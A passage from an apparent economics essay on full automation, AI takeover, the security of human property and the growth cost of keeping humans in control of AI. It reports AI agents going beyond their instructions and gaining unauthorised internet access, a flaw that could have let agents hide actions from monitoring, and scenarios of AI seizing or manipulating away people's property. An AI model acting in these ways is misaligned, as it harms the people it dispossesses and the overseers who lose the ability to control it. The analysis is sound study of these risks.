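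Owners could also make seizure less rewarding. Salib and Goldstein suggest in a footnote that people might set up a "dead hand", a system that would automatically destroy resources valuable to AIs after a successful takeover. They compare it to the Russian system that could reportedly launch nuclear weapons even after the country's leaders had died. The threat wouldn't depend on human labour and could remain in place after any single sale. But an AI capable of a takeover might disable the system first, and a false alarm could destroy things that people need too.

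Full automation affects Thompson's four cases differently:

- **Punishment** still works in principle, because people can punish the theft of zinc whether or not they dug it up. But it requires the power that people lose in a takeover.
- **Moving to a rival** helps only people who can bring something valuable with them. They can't move a mine or a field, and portable wealth might buy them protection only until they had spent it.
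- **Taxation** no longer gives the AI a reason to look after people, because its future income doesn't depend on their work.
- **Payment in advance** fails for the same reason. A threat to stop digging is empty when machines can dig.

Thompson considers a self-sufficient AI that harms people, for example by polluting, and suggests that they could bribe it to pollute less. It is hard to see what they could offer an AI that needs nothing from them. An AI beyond the reach of any court could also take the bribe and keep polluting.

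The remaining reason an AI might leave people's property alone is that taking it may not be worth the trouble. People as a group could live on a very small part of a fully automated economy's output, perhaps about 2% of the new income in the earlier land example, which also limits what an AI could gain by dispossessing them. If a fight would destroy 3% of the economy, the AI would do better to leave them alone. But a fight would probably do less damage as the AI grew stronger, and a patient AI could wait until it had more to gain than lose.

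### An economy in which AI tolerates people

If AI still stood to lose more than it gained by seizing people's property, people would live mainly on assets they had acquired before the takeover, such as land, shares, savings and perhaps pensions. AI would tolerate these people but not employ them. They might still work for one another. Salib and Goldstein point out that people will go on hiring other people where AI labour is too valuable for them to afford. A town on land that people still owned could have farmers, teachers and barbers, and buy cheap medicines and machines from the AI economy around it.

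How well people lived would depend largely on what they owned when the AI took over. Someone with farmland could grow food on some of it and rent out the rest. Someone with shares in an AI company would have an income only if the company still paid dividends. People with neither would depend on relatives, charity or jobs working for people who owned something. Human governments could tax the owners to support everyone else, as long as the AI let them, but they couldn't make the AI contribute.

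People's share of the economy would also shrink if they spent all their income while AI reinvested. If AI's capital grew by 20% a year, a 2% share would fall below 0.01% in 30 years. This might make people safer, because the AI would have less and less to gain by taking what they own.

Land would be the exception, because its value to the AI would rise as the machine economy grew. The AI would have more and more reason to take farms from people who kept them. If they sold, they could buy almost anything except other land to grow food on. Keeping the land would be safer only if someone strong enough to stop the AI still enforced their ownership.

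## Whether property rights outlast the need for human work

In most hopeful accounts of full automation, people live on what they own, which works only while somebody enforces their property rights. Today courts and police enforce these rights even for people who have never worked. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether anyone would still enforce them once people had nothing to offer but their property.

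### What economic models leave unstated

Kulveit (2026), who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, complains in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* that economists studying full automation change a few numbers and keep the rest of today's economy as it is. He thinks their mathematics is usually right, but he objects to assumptions so basic that economists rarely state them.

One assumption in models of full automation is that property is secure. A property right is often a row in a database run by a state or company. It protects the owner only while the state has the force to uphold it, can detect violations and is willing to act. Totalitarian and colonial regimes have repeatedly shown that owners can lose everything when power changes hands. A model that assumes secure property therefore also assumes something about who governs, usually implicitly.

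Economists also tend to assume that people's preferences are fairly stable and serve their own interests. Kulveit compares people dealing with a much more capable AI to a five-year-old dealing with her parents. Her parents can sometimes force her to do things, but often they can change what she wants just by pointing out a consequence or showing her something new. The law protects children from some kinds of influence because they can't protect themselves. Kulveit thinks adults may come to need similar protection, in which case economists could no longer presume that a voluntary deal is good for both sides.

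The third assumption is that AI is a tool. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also criticises even the most advanced frameworks for treating AI as something people operate. Unlike a tractor, AI may make many decisions, learn new jobs, multiply as fast as investment allows, and perhaps own property. Kulveit argues that if AI spends money on its own goals, economists should probably count that spending as consumption, although no person benefits from it.

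Some AI safety researchers argue that the word "capital" is misleading because it makes people think of something like an injection-moulding machine, which will never found a company, hire staff or decide that it would do better without its owner. An AI capable of full automation could do all of these. They also object that economics courses compare trade with isolation and leave out robbery, which is sometimes more profitable than either. This criticism is fair to introductory textbooks but less fair to the economists who work on the subject, since Thompson's model begins with the choice between trading and stealing, and Growiec and Prettner's includes a takeover.

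### The economists' reply

A model that assumes human control can still be useful if the assumption is explicit. In the abstract of *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) state that their conclusions apply to a world with "human-aligned" AI. Readers who expect an AI takeover can therefore tell from the abstract that the conclusions don't cover it.

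Their model even leaves room for AI that keeps some of the income. It includes a fraction of capital that foreigners own, and they point out that for inequality among a country's own people it makes no difference whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems take that income. In simplified form, before tax, people's property income is

(1 − ζ)R

where R is all income from property and ζ is the fraction that goes to foreigners or autonomous AI. In the earlier land example, ζ could reach 98% before people as a group had less income than they started with. But Growiec and colleagues treat ζ as given. The formula tells people what they lose if AI's share rises, but not whether it will.

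Kulveit gives a numerical argument against models that rely on many unstated assumptions. If an analysis makes ten, each with a 60% chance of being right, and any error would reverse the result, the analysis has a 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, chance of holding. This treats the assumptions as independent, which they probably aren't. Secure property, working courts and obedient AI all depend largely on whether people keep control. If all ten assumptions depended entirely on that, the probability would be 60%.

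"AI stays aligned" is too vague a condition, because an economist also has to say whom the AI is aligned with. For example, a billionaire might set up a foundation to advance science, put AI in charge because people would be less reliable, and tell it to reinvest everything it earns. The AI would do exactly what its founder asked and steal from nobody, but none of its income would ever reach a person. If there were enough such foundations, people could end up owning almost nothing.

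Economists can also reply that AI agents may consume very little. An AI that spends money only as its owner wishes has no consumption of its own, and the owner gets the benefit. Even an AI with its own goals may not want food, holidays or houses. This may help keep the prices of those things down, but it would not protect people's share of ownership, because the less an AI consumes, the faster its share of the world's capital grows.

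### Four ways to lose a claim

People who debate whether property rights will survive often confuse four dangers. Only one requires anyone to break the law, and most can occur while humans still control AI.

| How the claim fails | What happens to the owner | Possible while people control AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure | Somebody takes the property by force | Yes, if a ruler has obedient machines to do it |
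| Dilution | The owner keeps the property, but others' wealth grows faster | Yes, and it already happens between families |
| Rule changes by a state that AI runs | Taxes or new laws make the property worthless or too expensive to keep | Only in part, since a parliament that still has power can repeal them |
| Manipulation | The owner agrees to a bad sale or gives up control | Yes, if a company or government uses AI to persuade people |

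### Why AIs might not seize what people own

The idea that people could live safely as the retired owners of a machine economy is older than today's AI. Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law To Values*, compares choosing future robots to choosing a country to retire to. A pensioner can live among people who don't share her values as long as they respect her property. He thinks people could have a long and prosperous retirement if robots kept the peace with them using the same law they used among themselves.

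In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that AIs with wealth of their own would have reason not to rob people, because they would depend on secure property and robbing people would make everyone's property less secure. Like Salib and Goldstein, he wants AIs to have the right to own property and make contracts, but his argument doesn't require AIs to want human labour. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories.

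Assadi illustrates this with Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution and take it, and Alaska would lose a war to stop them. Assadi thinks they don't partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because everyone else would fear being next and would stop working and investing. He also cites War Communism, the Bolsheviks' attempt between 1918 and 1921 to nationalise industry and requisition crops. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation can't account for the whole collapse.

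The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raises a more serious problem. Confiscation ruins an economy because owners stop producing, but people who no longer work are already producing nothing. AIs could agree to protect everyone who does useful work and take everything from those who don't.

Assadi replies that AIs will also become obsolete. Suppose there are three grades of AI and the best one proposes to rob people because they are useless. The weakest grade still has work, but better models will eventually replace it too, leaving it with only its savings, so it has good reason to oppose a rule that the useless lose their property. This argument is clever, but it fails if existing AIs can upgrade themselves indefinitely, because they then need not fear obsolescence. Assadi asks why people couldn't then be upgraded as well, but software is probably much easier to upgrade than a brain.

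His argument also fails if a single AI, or a group of AIs that coordinate almost perfectly, quickly outgrows the whole economy, because it then needs nobody else's investment. Assadi puts the chance of AI software improving itself explosively at 5 to 10%. He also puts the risk of an outcome like extinction or human slavery at 5 to 10% if AIs receive property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. These are one person's guesses, but they show that even the argument's main defender doesn't regard it as a guarantee.

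Filan also worries that one AI seizing human property could lead others to follow. Suppose each AI has a 0.5% chance of trying. With 200 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one tries is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Once one succeeds, property is less secure and the others have less to lose by joining in. Assadi suggests that AIs might police one another to prevent this, but they would have to do so reliably and against AIs at least as strong as themselves.

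### How owners could fall behind without losing anything

*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* assumes peace and respect for the law, and still concludes that people will end up with a tiny share of the economy. New kinds of wealth keep appearing, and existing owners never capture all of it. If a fraction q of capital passes to newcomers in each round of growth, the original owners' share after n rounds is

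(1 − q)ⁿ

The essay uses a loss of 1% per round as an example, but at that rate the owners' share takes 69 rounds to halve. Its guess is that established owners have historically kept less than half of the new value. If they lose half in each round, about 3% of their original share remains after five rounds. The conclusion therefore depends on how much owners lose per round, for which the essay offers historical impressions but no measurements.

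It does explain why the leak could be large. Savers can buy an index fund, but such funds mostly hold large, established companies, and nobody can buy a share of every start-up, even in Silicon Valley. If AIs start the most successful new companies and need little outside money, people may never be offered any shares. Some assets may have no human owner at all. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) discusses the output of autonomous AI when ownership cannot be traced. Under an old rule it quotes, things belonging to no one go to the first taker, which in a machine economy would usually be a machine.

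People may also own a company without having much influence over it. Managers already know far more about a business than its shareholders do, and AI managers would widen the gap. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, while the speed at which people can think and learn limits how far the cost of checking the result can fall. Shareholders could therefore afford to check less and less of what their company did, including whether it paid them what it owed.

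People whose share shrinks can still grow richer, like the slower-saving family in the earlier example, and the essay predicts that they will live much better for a long time. But a group with a very small share can do little to prevent the other three kinds of loss.

### Losing property through taxes and new laws

An AI that runs the state could use taxes to force people off their land without stealing it. Suppose it taxes land at 80% of what each plot would earn in its most profitable use. If a data centre operator would pay $50,000 a year for the land under a small house, the homeowner owes $40,000 a year. Someone living on a pension of $30,000 a year would have to sell. The tax applies equally to people and machines, and economists have long liked land taxes because they don't discourage production.

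This tax is a harder case for Assadi than open robbery. Working AIs would have no reason to fear being next, since they could pay the tax out of what they earned from the land. Obsolete AIs living on their savings would have reason to object, but would need enough influence to stop the tax.

People could also lose control of the rules through elections. If AIs could vote, one that copied itself a million times might gain a million votes. Kulveit points out that economists normally assume they can count the participants in a market, and that there may be no natural way to count AIs that can split and merge. Denying AIs the vote would avoid this problem, but they could still write the laws if legislators relied on them for drafting and advice.

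The best evidence against this pessimism is that modern states already support many people who don't work. Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that nearly every developed country makes large payments to elderly, disabled and destitute people, and they think it may be "too fatalistic" to assume that states will inevitably abandon them. Taxpayers pay partly because other taxpayers would punish anyone who cheated, and robot owners could in principle continue that arrangement. *Give AIs a stake in the future* similarly argues that an American with a six-figure income gives up roughly 20% of it to support old people, mostly strangers, because paying is easier than emigrating or becoming an outlaw. AIs might accept a similar tax for the same reason, though probably not a 99% tax.

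These payments to old people show that a group can receive support without producing anything. But old people vote, and most younger people love their parents and expect to grow old themselves. AIs might similarly expect to be replaced someday, but have none of the other reasons to support humans. A comment on *Give AIs a stake in the future* adds that groups seem rarely, if ever, to have kept their political power after losing all their economic power.

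### Persuading people to give their property away

An AI that wanted a farm could also persuade the owner to trade it away. Suppose a farmer consults an AI about his retirement, and over several months it convinces him that farming is pointless and that he should exchange his land for a lifetime subscription to entertainment. If he signs willingly, a court would probably uphold the contract, and an economic model that assumes stable preferences would count the trade as a gain for both sides.

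This could happen even if the AI is under human control, because it may be obeying a property company that wants the land. Ordinary consumer law might catch lies, but a sufficiently capable AI might not need to lie. Stricter rules, such as a ban on selling the last piece of land that a family needs to support itself, would protect people better but would limit what they can do with their property. The same kind of persuasion could lead voters to hand over control of the state, after which the rules would no longer protect anybody.

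### Three groups that held wealth without power

The Cherokee are the clearest example of seizure. According to Assadi, President Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming so that they would need less land and the United States could acquire the rest. The Cherokee did so and also adopted a government similar to the American one. White settlers moved on to their land anyway, and Andrew Jackson's administration broke the treaties and sent the Cherokee to Oklahoma.

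Assadi argues that this was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because other tribes stopped trusting American promises and the wars that followed were expensive. He may be right, but that didn't protect the Cherokee, because individual settlers gained land while the whole country bore the cost, and the government lacked the means or the will to stop them. AIs would have to solve this problem for Assadi's argument to work. Jefferson's policy is not very reassuring either. In the AXRP interview, Assadi considers it economically rational but estimates that it would have left the tribes about 10% of their land.

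Some Indian royal houses did much better. They kept their lands and titles for generations under British rule, though Britain was much stronger, and the rulers of Hyderabad lost theirs only in 1948, after the British had left. But these princes still governed their territories under British supervision, which saved Britain the trouble of doing it. Assadi says Spain made the Aztec royal family Spanish nobles for much the same reason. People might be useful to an AI in this way for a while after a takeover, but probably not once it could run everything itself.

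Europe's landed aristocracy is an example of dilution. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* points out that landowners entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the government, but within 100 to 200 years they had at most a minor role. In many countries this happened peacefully. Industrialists started with much less, but factories and railways grew faster than rents.

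Readers of the essay disagree about whether the aristocrats' wealth survived. One says that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replies that this counts only the families who have kept their titles, perhaps 1,500 people in Britain today, whereas 18th-century Europe had 3 to 4 million nobles among 170 to 190 million people. Neither gives figures on what happened to the other families. The essay suggests that many descendants live better than their ancestors did, with modern medicine and a family house in the country. That would be a good outcome for people after full automation, but the aristocrats' descendants could also take jobs in the new economy, and their governments were run by people who counted them as fellow citizens.

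The Cherokee could farm and fight, the princes could govern, and the aristocrats could work, so none of these groups was as useless to the powerful as people might be to AI. History therefore doesn't settle the disagreement, but it does count against both the view that stronger groups always take everything and the view that they leave property alone whenever seizing it would be a mistake.

### Evidence that would move each side

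Assadi's argument could be tested before any takeover. If AIs began to own property, some would soon become obsolete, and other AIs could try to take their savings or change the rules at their expense. If newer AIs defended the obsolete ones without human pressure, pessimists should take the argument much more seriously. If they didn't, people would have little reason to expect AIs to treat them any better.

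The figure to watch for dilution is the share of new companies that people own, directly or through pension funds, and actually receive payments from. Pessimists would have to reconsider if this share stayed high through a decade in which AIs founded most new companies. If it fell steadily even though people were saving and investing, economists could no longer treat ζ as a fixed number. They would also have to count AI-run foundations that never pay anyone, because ordinary statistics might record these as human property.

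If a government could still enforce taxes and court judgments against the largest AI companies, and could repeal a law that its AI advisers recommended keeping, that would support Trammell and Ho's view that transfers can last. Repeated failures to collect would support Kulveit's view, even if every property title remained valid on paper. If people who relied on the other party's AI in a sale regularly made worse deals than people with independent advice, and later regretted them, that would be evidence of manipulation, and economists could no longer treat their consent as proof that they had gained.

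## Whether keeping people in charge slows growth

Most of what protects people's income works only while people control AI, so it matters how much keeping control slows growth. Growiec and Prettner put growth at 1.75% a year without an AI takeover and at 20 to 30% a year with one. Output would take 213 years to grow 40-fold, the increase in the earlier land example, at 1.75% a year, but 17 years at 25%. If control slowed growth that much, people who insisted on it would give up, for many generations, nearly all the wealth that full automation could bring.

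But keeping people in charge probably slows growth by much less than the gap between the two growth rates. How much less depends mainly on how much AI work one person can supervise.

### Why human decisions could hold back an economy

For the long run, Growiec and Prettner leave human muscle out of their hardware and software model and split software, which directs the machines, into its two sources:

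H = AhN and Ψ = AψχK

Human thinking H depends on the level of technology A, the average person's skill h and the population N. Digital software Ψ depends on the same technology, the efficiency of algorithms ψ and the stock of computing power χK, which is part of total capital K.

If machines can do all the thinking that people do, the two sources simply add up, and human thinking becomes a negligible part of the total as computers multiply. Hardware and software then both grow in line with K, and so does output. If some of the thinking has to come from people, output is roughly

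Y = F(αK, γAhN)

where α and γ are constants. More machines raise only the first input, so long-run growth depends on how fast technology makes people more productive.

Suppose one unit of output takes one unit of hardware and one of software, and the economy has 100 of each. Under full automation, doubling the machines doubles both inputs, and output rises to 200. If people supply the software, doubling the machines leaves half the hardware idle, and output stays at 100 until people get better at directing the machines. If they improve by 1.75% a year, output grows at the same rate, however many machines the economy builds.

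Growiec and Prettner count managing companies, governing countries and commanding armies among the tasks that production requires. If people keep making these decisions, they become the bottleneck even when AI does everything else. Growiec and Prettner conclude that explosive growth, which they define as growth at least ten times faster than in the past, "in fact requires AI takeover".

The weak point in this argument is how much output a human decision can cover. If people make the same number of decisions each year, output grows exactly as fast as output per decision. An economy under human direction can therefore grow by 20% a year if each decision covers 20% more output every year. After 20 years each decision would cover 38 times as much, so a minister who now approves one power station would approve 38 at a time. That may be feasible, since a board needs little more time to approve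 a budget of $38 billion than one of $1 billion. But the minister would know much less about each power station, and at some point the approval would become a formality.

People can also stay in control without making most of the decisions. In the earlier example, the pension fund's power to dismiss its investment AI doesn't slow the AI down on days when the fund doesn't use that power. An economy in which AI makes the decisions and people can overrule them could grow very fast without a takeover, unless people had to overrule the AI often.

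Growiec and Prettner add that fully automating either production or research would be enough for explosive growth. People might therefore keep control of governments, armies and factories and hand over only research to AI. But AI could use that research to design its own successors, which makes research a bad area to leave unsupervised.

### What the two growth rates compare

The 1.75% is a historical growth rate, from an economy without transformative AI. Growiec and Prettner expect faster growth if transformative AI arrives and people keep control of it, because more capable AI can do more jobs and do them better. They don't say how much faster, and they use the historical rate when they calculate human welfare without a takeover.

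Their calculation therefore compares an economy without transformative AI to one that transformative AI runs. It doesn't show how much of the extra growth comes from the technology and how much from giving up control. It also gives no growth rate for transformative AI with people in charge, the option most people would presumably prefer. The 1.75% forecast for an economy without transformative AI could itself be too high or too low. Growiec and Prettner point out that ageing populations and harder research could lower growth, while less powerful AI could raise it.

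The higher figure is also uncertain. The world's computing power has grown by 20 to 30% a year, and Growiec and Prettner assume that the rest of a fully automated economy would eventually keep up, without running short of energy or other equipment. They also test growth rates from 5 to 40%. At 5% a year, output would take 76 years to grow 40-fold. Mines, power stations and factories have never grown nearly as fast as computing, so a takeover might bring much less growth than the higher figure.

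### A boom without a takeover

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes a scenario in which US growth reaches 15% by 2030 without any transfer of power to AI. The paper attaches no probabilities to its scenarios. It was published by the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes Claude, so its results deserve some caution.

The calculation divides all work into tasks and asks how many of them AI can affect (m), how often people actually use it for those tasks (d), and how much it raises productivity each time (a, in logarithms). Labour initially earns 60% of income, so the gain in productivity is roughly

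0.6 × m × d × a

In the extreme scenario, AI can affect half of all tasks by 2030 and people use it for 60% of the work in them, so it performs 30% of all work, or almost half of today's cognitive work. Where it is used, it more than doubles productivity (a = 0.8). Multiplying these gives a gain of about 14%, and the exact solution is 13.4%. Output rises more, by 32%, mainly because higher returns attract investment, which makes the capital stock 56% larger than without AI.

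| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Output growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, 90% of AI's work replaces a person instead of helping one, and no new tasks appear for the people it displaces. Office and professional wages are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while wages in all other jobs are 34% higher because AI doesn't affect those jobs and what they produce is in demand. Total pay hardly changes, and nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital, whose income rises by 81%.

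This calculation does not require AI to run companies or governments. People still do more than half of the cognitive work and all the physical work, yet growth of 15.4% is just short of the tenfold acceleration that Growiec and Prettner think requires full automation. If growth could continue at 15%, output would take 26 years to grow 40-fold, about ten years longer than at 25%.

Growth probably couldn't continue at that rate in this model, though. It is fast in 2030 because AI is spreading quickly through office work, and it must slow once AI has spread to all office work. Growiec and Prettner's economy, by contrast, keeps growing because machines build more machines. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid advances in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030. They also leave out most of the feedback from AI research to better AI, and say their small gains from faster innovation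 are likely a lower bound. The scenario therefore makes 1.75% look much too low for powerful AI under human control, but doesn't show how fast such an economy could grow for decades.

Other assumptions push growth up. Korinek and colleagues let the supply of capital respond more strongly than five years of saving at past rates would allow, reasoning that investors around the world can finance data centres and build them in a year or two. They leave out catastrophic risks and politics. A government that responded to 12% unemployment by restricting AI would change the result, as would a serious accident. They also assume that people cannot lose control of AI, and they include no separate cost for supervising it.

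### The cost of checking AI's work

Supervision could take away much of that growth. In the extreme scenario, AI cuts the cost of a $100 task to about $45. If human checking adds $20, the task costs $65, and the economy-wide productivity gain drops from about 14% to about 8%.

Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu treat checking AI's work as the central problem in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. People adopted AI first for chat, pictures and short pieces of code, where they can judge the result in seconds. A plan for a new factory might take months to check, and it might take years to learn whether an AI's long-term investment strategy is sound. As AI takes on longer jobs, more of its work becomes cheap to produce but too expensive to check. Even if essential human oversight were only 1% of the work and AI did the rest, that oversight would hold back growth.

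The economy could still grow a lot before the need for human checking limited it. Suppose everybody who now works switches to checking AI, and checking a product takes 1% of the labour that making it used to take. The same number of people could then oversee 100 times as much output, which an economy growing by 20% a year would take 25 years to reach. If checking takes 20% of the old labour, people could oversee only five times as much, and the economy would reach that limit in nine years. Human review could therefore allow a long boom and still stop it in the end, unless the labour needed for checking fell.

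Catalini and colleagues fear that having people check AI's work will become more expensive. Junior staff learn by doing routine work, and if AI does that work, fewer of them will become experts who can judge it. Meanwhile, senior staff write down what they know in a form that helps train their replacements. Employers could use a second AI to check the first, but two systems with similar training may miss the same mistakes.

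Better tools could condense thousands of an AI's actions into something an expert can read, simulated practice could train new experts, and developers could build AI to act cautiously when nobody can check it. Catalini and colleagues want companies and governments to invest in these remedies because more computing power does not automatically bring them.

Their argument also casts doubt on the gains from giving up control. In Growiec and Prettner's model, removing slow human decisions raises output. But Catalini and colleagues argue that unchecked work may meet its formal targets without being what anyone wanted, so measured output can rise sharply while people benefit little. For instance, an AI might produce a thousand medical reports a day that look right but are no use to a doctor. Part of the 20 to 30% growth could then be worthless.

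This is too pessimistic for work in which mistakes are small and easy to detect later. Factories inspect only a sample of their bolts, and companies could check an AI's invoices the same way. Sampling works much less well when a single mistake could be disastrous, or when an AI could behave differently while someone is watching.

Companies may also check less than they should because other people bear part of the damage. If an AI makes a serious mistake in one job out of 100 and each mistake costs $5,000, the average damage is $50 a job, so a $20 check that catches these mistakes is worthwhile. A company that pays for only a fifth of the damage loses $10 a job without the check, so it skips it. Human control then costs the company more than it saves the company, even though it saves money overall.

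### How dependence on AI could feed itself

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the competitive pressure to delegate decisions to AI, which Growiec and Prettner also describe, grows as companies delegate more. The more decisions AI makes, the faster and more complicated business becomes, until people can't manage it without still more AI.

People already delegate a good deal of work to AI. According to Korinek and colleagues, about half of the use of Claude's chat service looks like automation, in which the user hands a task to the AI to carry out. Where businesses connect Claude directly to their own software, the share is about three quarters. These figures do not measure whether people could take the tasks back.

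At first, human control reduces output because people slow the machines down. Once people depend on the machines and nobody else can do their work, stopping them could reduce output far more. The right to dismiss an AI, which cost the pension fund nothing, can then become too expensive to use. For example, a hospital that lets AI plan its nurses' shifts can switch the AI off for a week while someone on staff still knows how to plan them. If that person has retired and the AI now changes the shifts every few minutes, switching it off might mean closing wards.

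Hendrycks and colleagues argue convincingly for the direction of this process but don't estimate its speed, and they make it sound more inevitable than it is. Hospitals keep generators for power cuts even though they rarely need them. Governments could similarly require essential services to practise running without AI, though this would make the services somewhat less efficient. The requirement would be hardest to enforce where countries compete, since a government that imposed it alone might fall behind.

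The conflict between speed and control may be sharpest in AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, the AIs would do a decade's work in a year. If people had to approve every step, research would return to something like its old pace. If they instead paused the AIs for a week after each month of work, the decade's work would take about 64 weeks, still eight times faster than before. But people might not be able to understand ten months' worth of progress in a week, and Hendrycks and colleagues think that losing control is highly likely if anyone lets such a process run at full speed.

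### What the pauses of 2026 cost

People have already had to decide when to slow AI down. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI halted development twice within three months. The first pause followed the July disclosure of a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI announced the second on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while using government websites. Later reports link the second pause to a research model that had gained limited internet access it wasn't supposed to have.

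OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days by its own count, and training resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A company that had to pause for 11 days every three months would lose 44 days a year, or 12% of its training time. If economic growth depended only on training time, growth of 20% would fall to 17.6%. Growth would fall to 1.75% only if the company stopped for 11 months of every year. Pauses this short would slow growth far too little to explain the gap between Growiec and Prettner's two growth rates.

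AI can also speed up work substantially before people hand over the decisions. METR estimates that AI already makes Anthropic's research nearly twice as fast while people still run the company, although nobody knows how much faster the work would go without supervision.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which the company fixed before it resumed training. AI can therefore do some of the supervision, and the cost need not rise as fast as the amount of AI that people have to supervise.

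The low cost may also mean that OpenAI was supervising too little. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. The company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Stopping AI for 11 days costs little, but the monitoring needed to know when to stop it could cost much more.

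The pauses were also short and covered training and the company's internal use of its best models. Switching off services that banks or hospitals relied on would have been a much harder test. Condon reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for a slowdown, while President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China. OpenAI expects to have to pause again, and a company might find it much harder to stop for six months while a rival caught up.

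### Measuring the output lost to human review

A company could measure how much human control reduces AI's output by giving AI the same jobs twice, once with human review and once without, in a closed environment where mistakes can't do any harm. Independent experts would then count the usable results. Suppose the AI completes 100 jobs without review, 85 of them usable, and with review it completes 70 usable jobs in the same time. Review has then reduced usable output by 1 − 70/85, or 18%. Comparing the 70 with all 100 jobs would put the loss at 30%, because it would count the bad work as output.

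The trend matters more than the first result. If the loss fell from 18% to 12% and then to 8% as AI and the tools for checking it improved, people would lose little by keeping control. If the loss kept rising because AI got faster while people didn't, Growiec and Prettner's bottleneck would be real, and the pressure to drop the review would grow each year.

Companies could also track how much useful output they get from each hour of human review. Suppose an AI takes eight hours to write a report and a person takes two hours to check it. If a better AI needs only one hour, the report is ready in three hours instead of ten, but each reviewer can still check only one report every two hours. Tools that cut the check to 15 minutes would let each reviewer check eight times as many reports. If output per hour of review rose by 20% a year across the economy, total output could grow 20% a year with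 the same number of reviewers.

Such trials would provide little evidence about governments and armies, where it would be unsafe to remove human decisions as an experiment. Even in companies, they would show only how much human review slows work, not whether the reviewers could still stop an AI that resisted.

Growth figures will also provide some evidence. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek expects the next year or two to show how quickly AI improves, spreads and raises productivity, although other economic shocks could hide the early signs. If growth reached 15% while people could still demonstrably stop and correct the systems behind it, the 1.75% estimate of growth achievable under human control would be plainly wrong. Slow growth would be much harder to interpret, because a shortage of electricity, factories or willing customers could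 cause it just as easily as human supervision could.

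## How much risk of losing control faster growth could justify

A takeover could be worth some risk if it brought growth of 20 to 30% a year and usually turned out well. Economists calculate how much risk by comparing people's welfare without a takeover to their expected welfare if they risk one. In one paper, the highest acceptable chance of extinction ranges from about 1 in 100,000 to nearly 100% with the same growth and discount rates, depending on how much extra wealth benefits people who are already rich.

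### Why extra wealth may add little to welfare

Growiec and Prettner measure well-being with a standard formula,

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

where C is consumption as a multiple of subsistence and θ is risk aversion, which says how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. At θ = 1 the formula becomes the logarithm of C. Life at bare subsistence has a value of zero, the same as death.

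| Consumption, as a multiple of subsistence | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 1.80 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 1.98 | 0.9999 |
| Upper limit | None | 2 | 1 |

At θ = 1, every hundredfold rise in consumption adds 4.61 to well-being, without limit. When θ is above 1, well-being cannot exceed 1/(θ − 1). At θ = 1.5 the maximum is 2, and a person who consumes 100 times the subsistence level already has 1.8, or 90% of it. Even in exchange for infinite wealth, that person should accept at most a 10% chance of death, because a 90% chance of 2 is worth the same as a certain 1.8. At θ = 2, the highest acceptable chance is 1%.

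Most estimates of individual risk aversion put θ above 1, and Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5.

### The gamble Growiec and Prettner's planner would take

Their planner chooses between two futures. Without a takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year and AI poses no danger. With one, everyone dies immediately with probability p. Otherwise the AI stays benevolent for ever and consumption grows by 30% a year. In both cases the planner adds up well-being over all future years and discounts it at 3% a year. If W₀ is total welfare without a takeover and W_A is welfare after a benevolent one, the planner is indifferent when

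(1 − p)W_A = W₀, or p = 1 − W₀/W_A

The highest acceptable p is about 45% at θ = 1, 0.28% at θ = 1.5 and 0.001% at θ = 2. (One passage of the paper misprints 0.28% as 0.0028%. The paper's table gives the figure as a probability, 0.0028, and its later discussion correctly gives 0.28%.) At θ = 0.7, the planner would accept any chance of extinction short of certainty.

Faster growth hardly changes the result at θ = 1.5. Growth of 40% instead of 30% raises the limit from 0.28% to 0.30%, and on the same assumptions an instant jump to infinite wealth would raise it only to 0.36%. This is because the planner regards people as already so well off that more wealth would add very little to their welfare.

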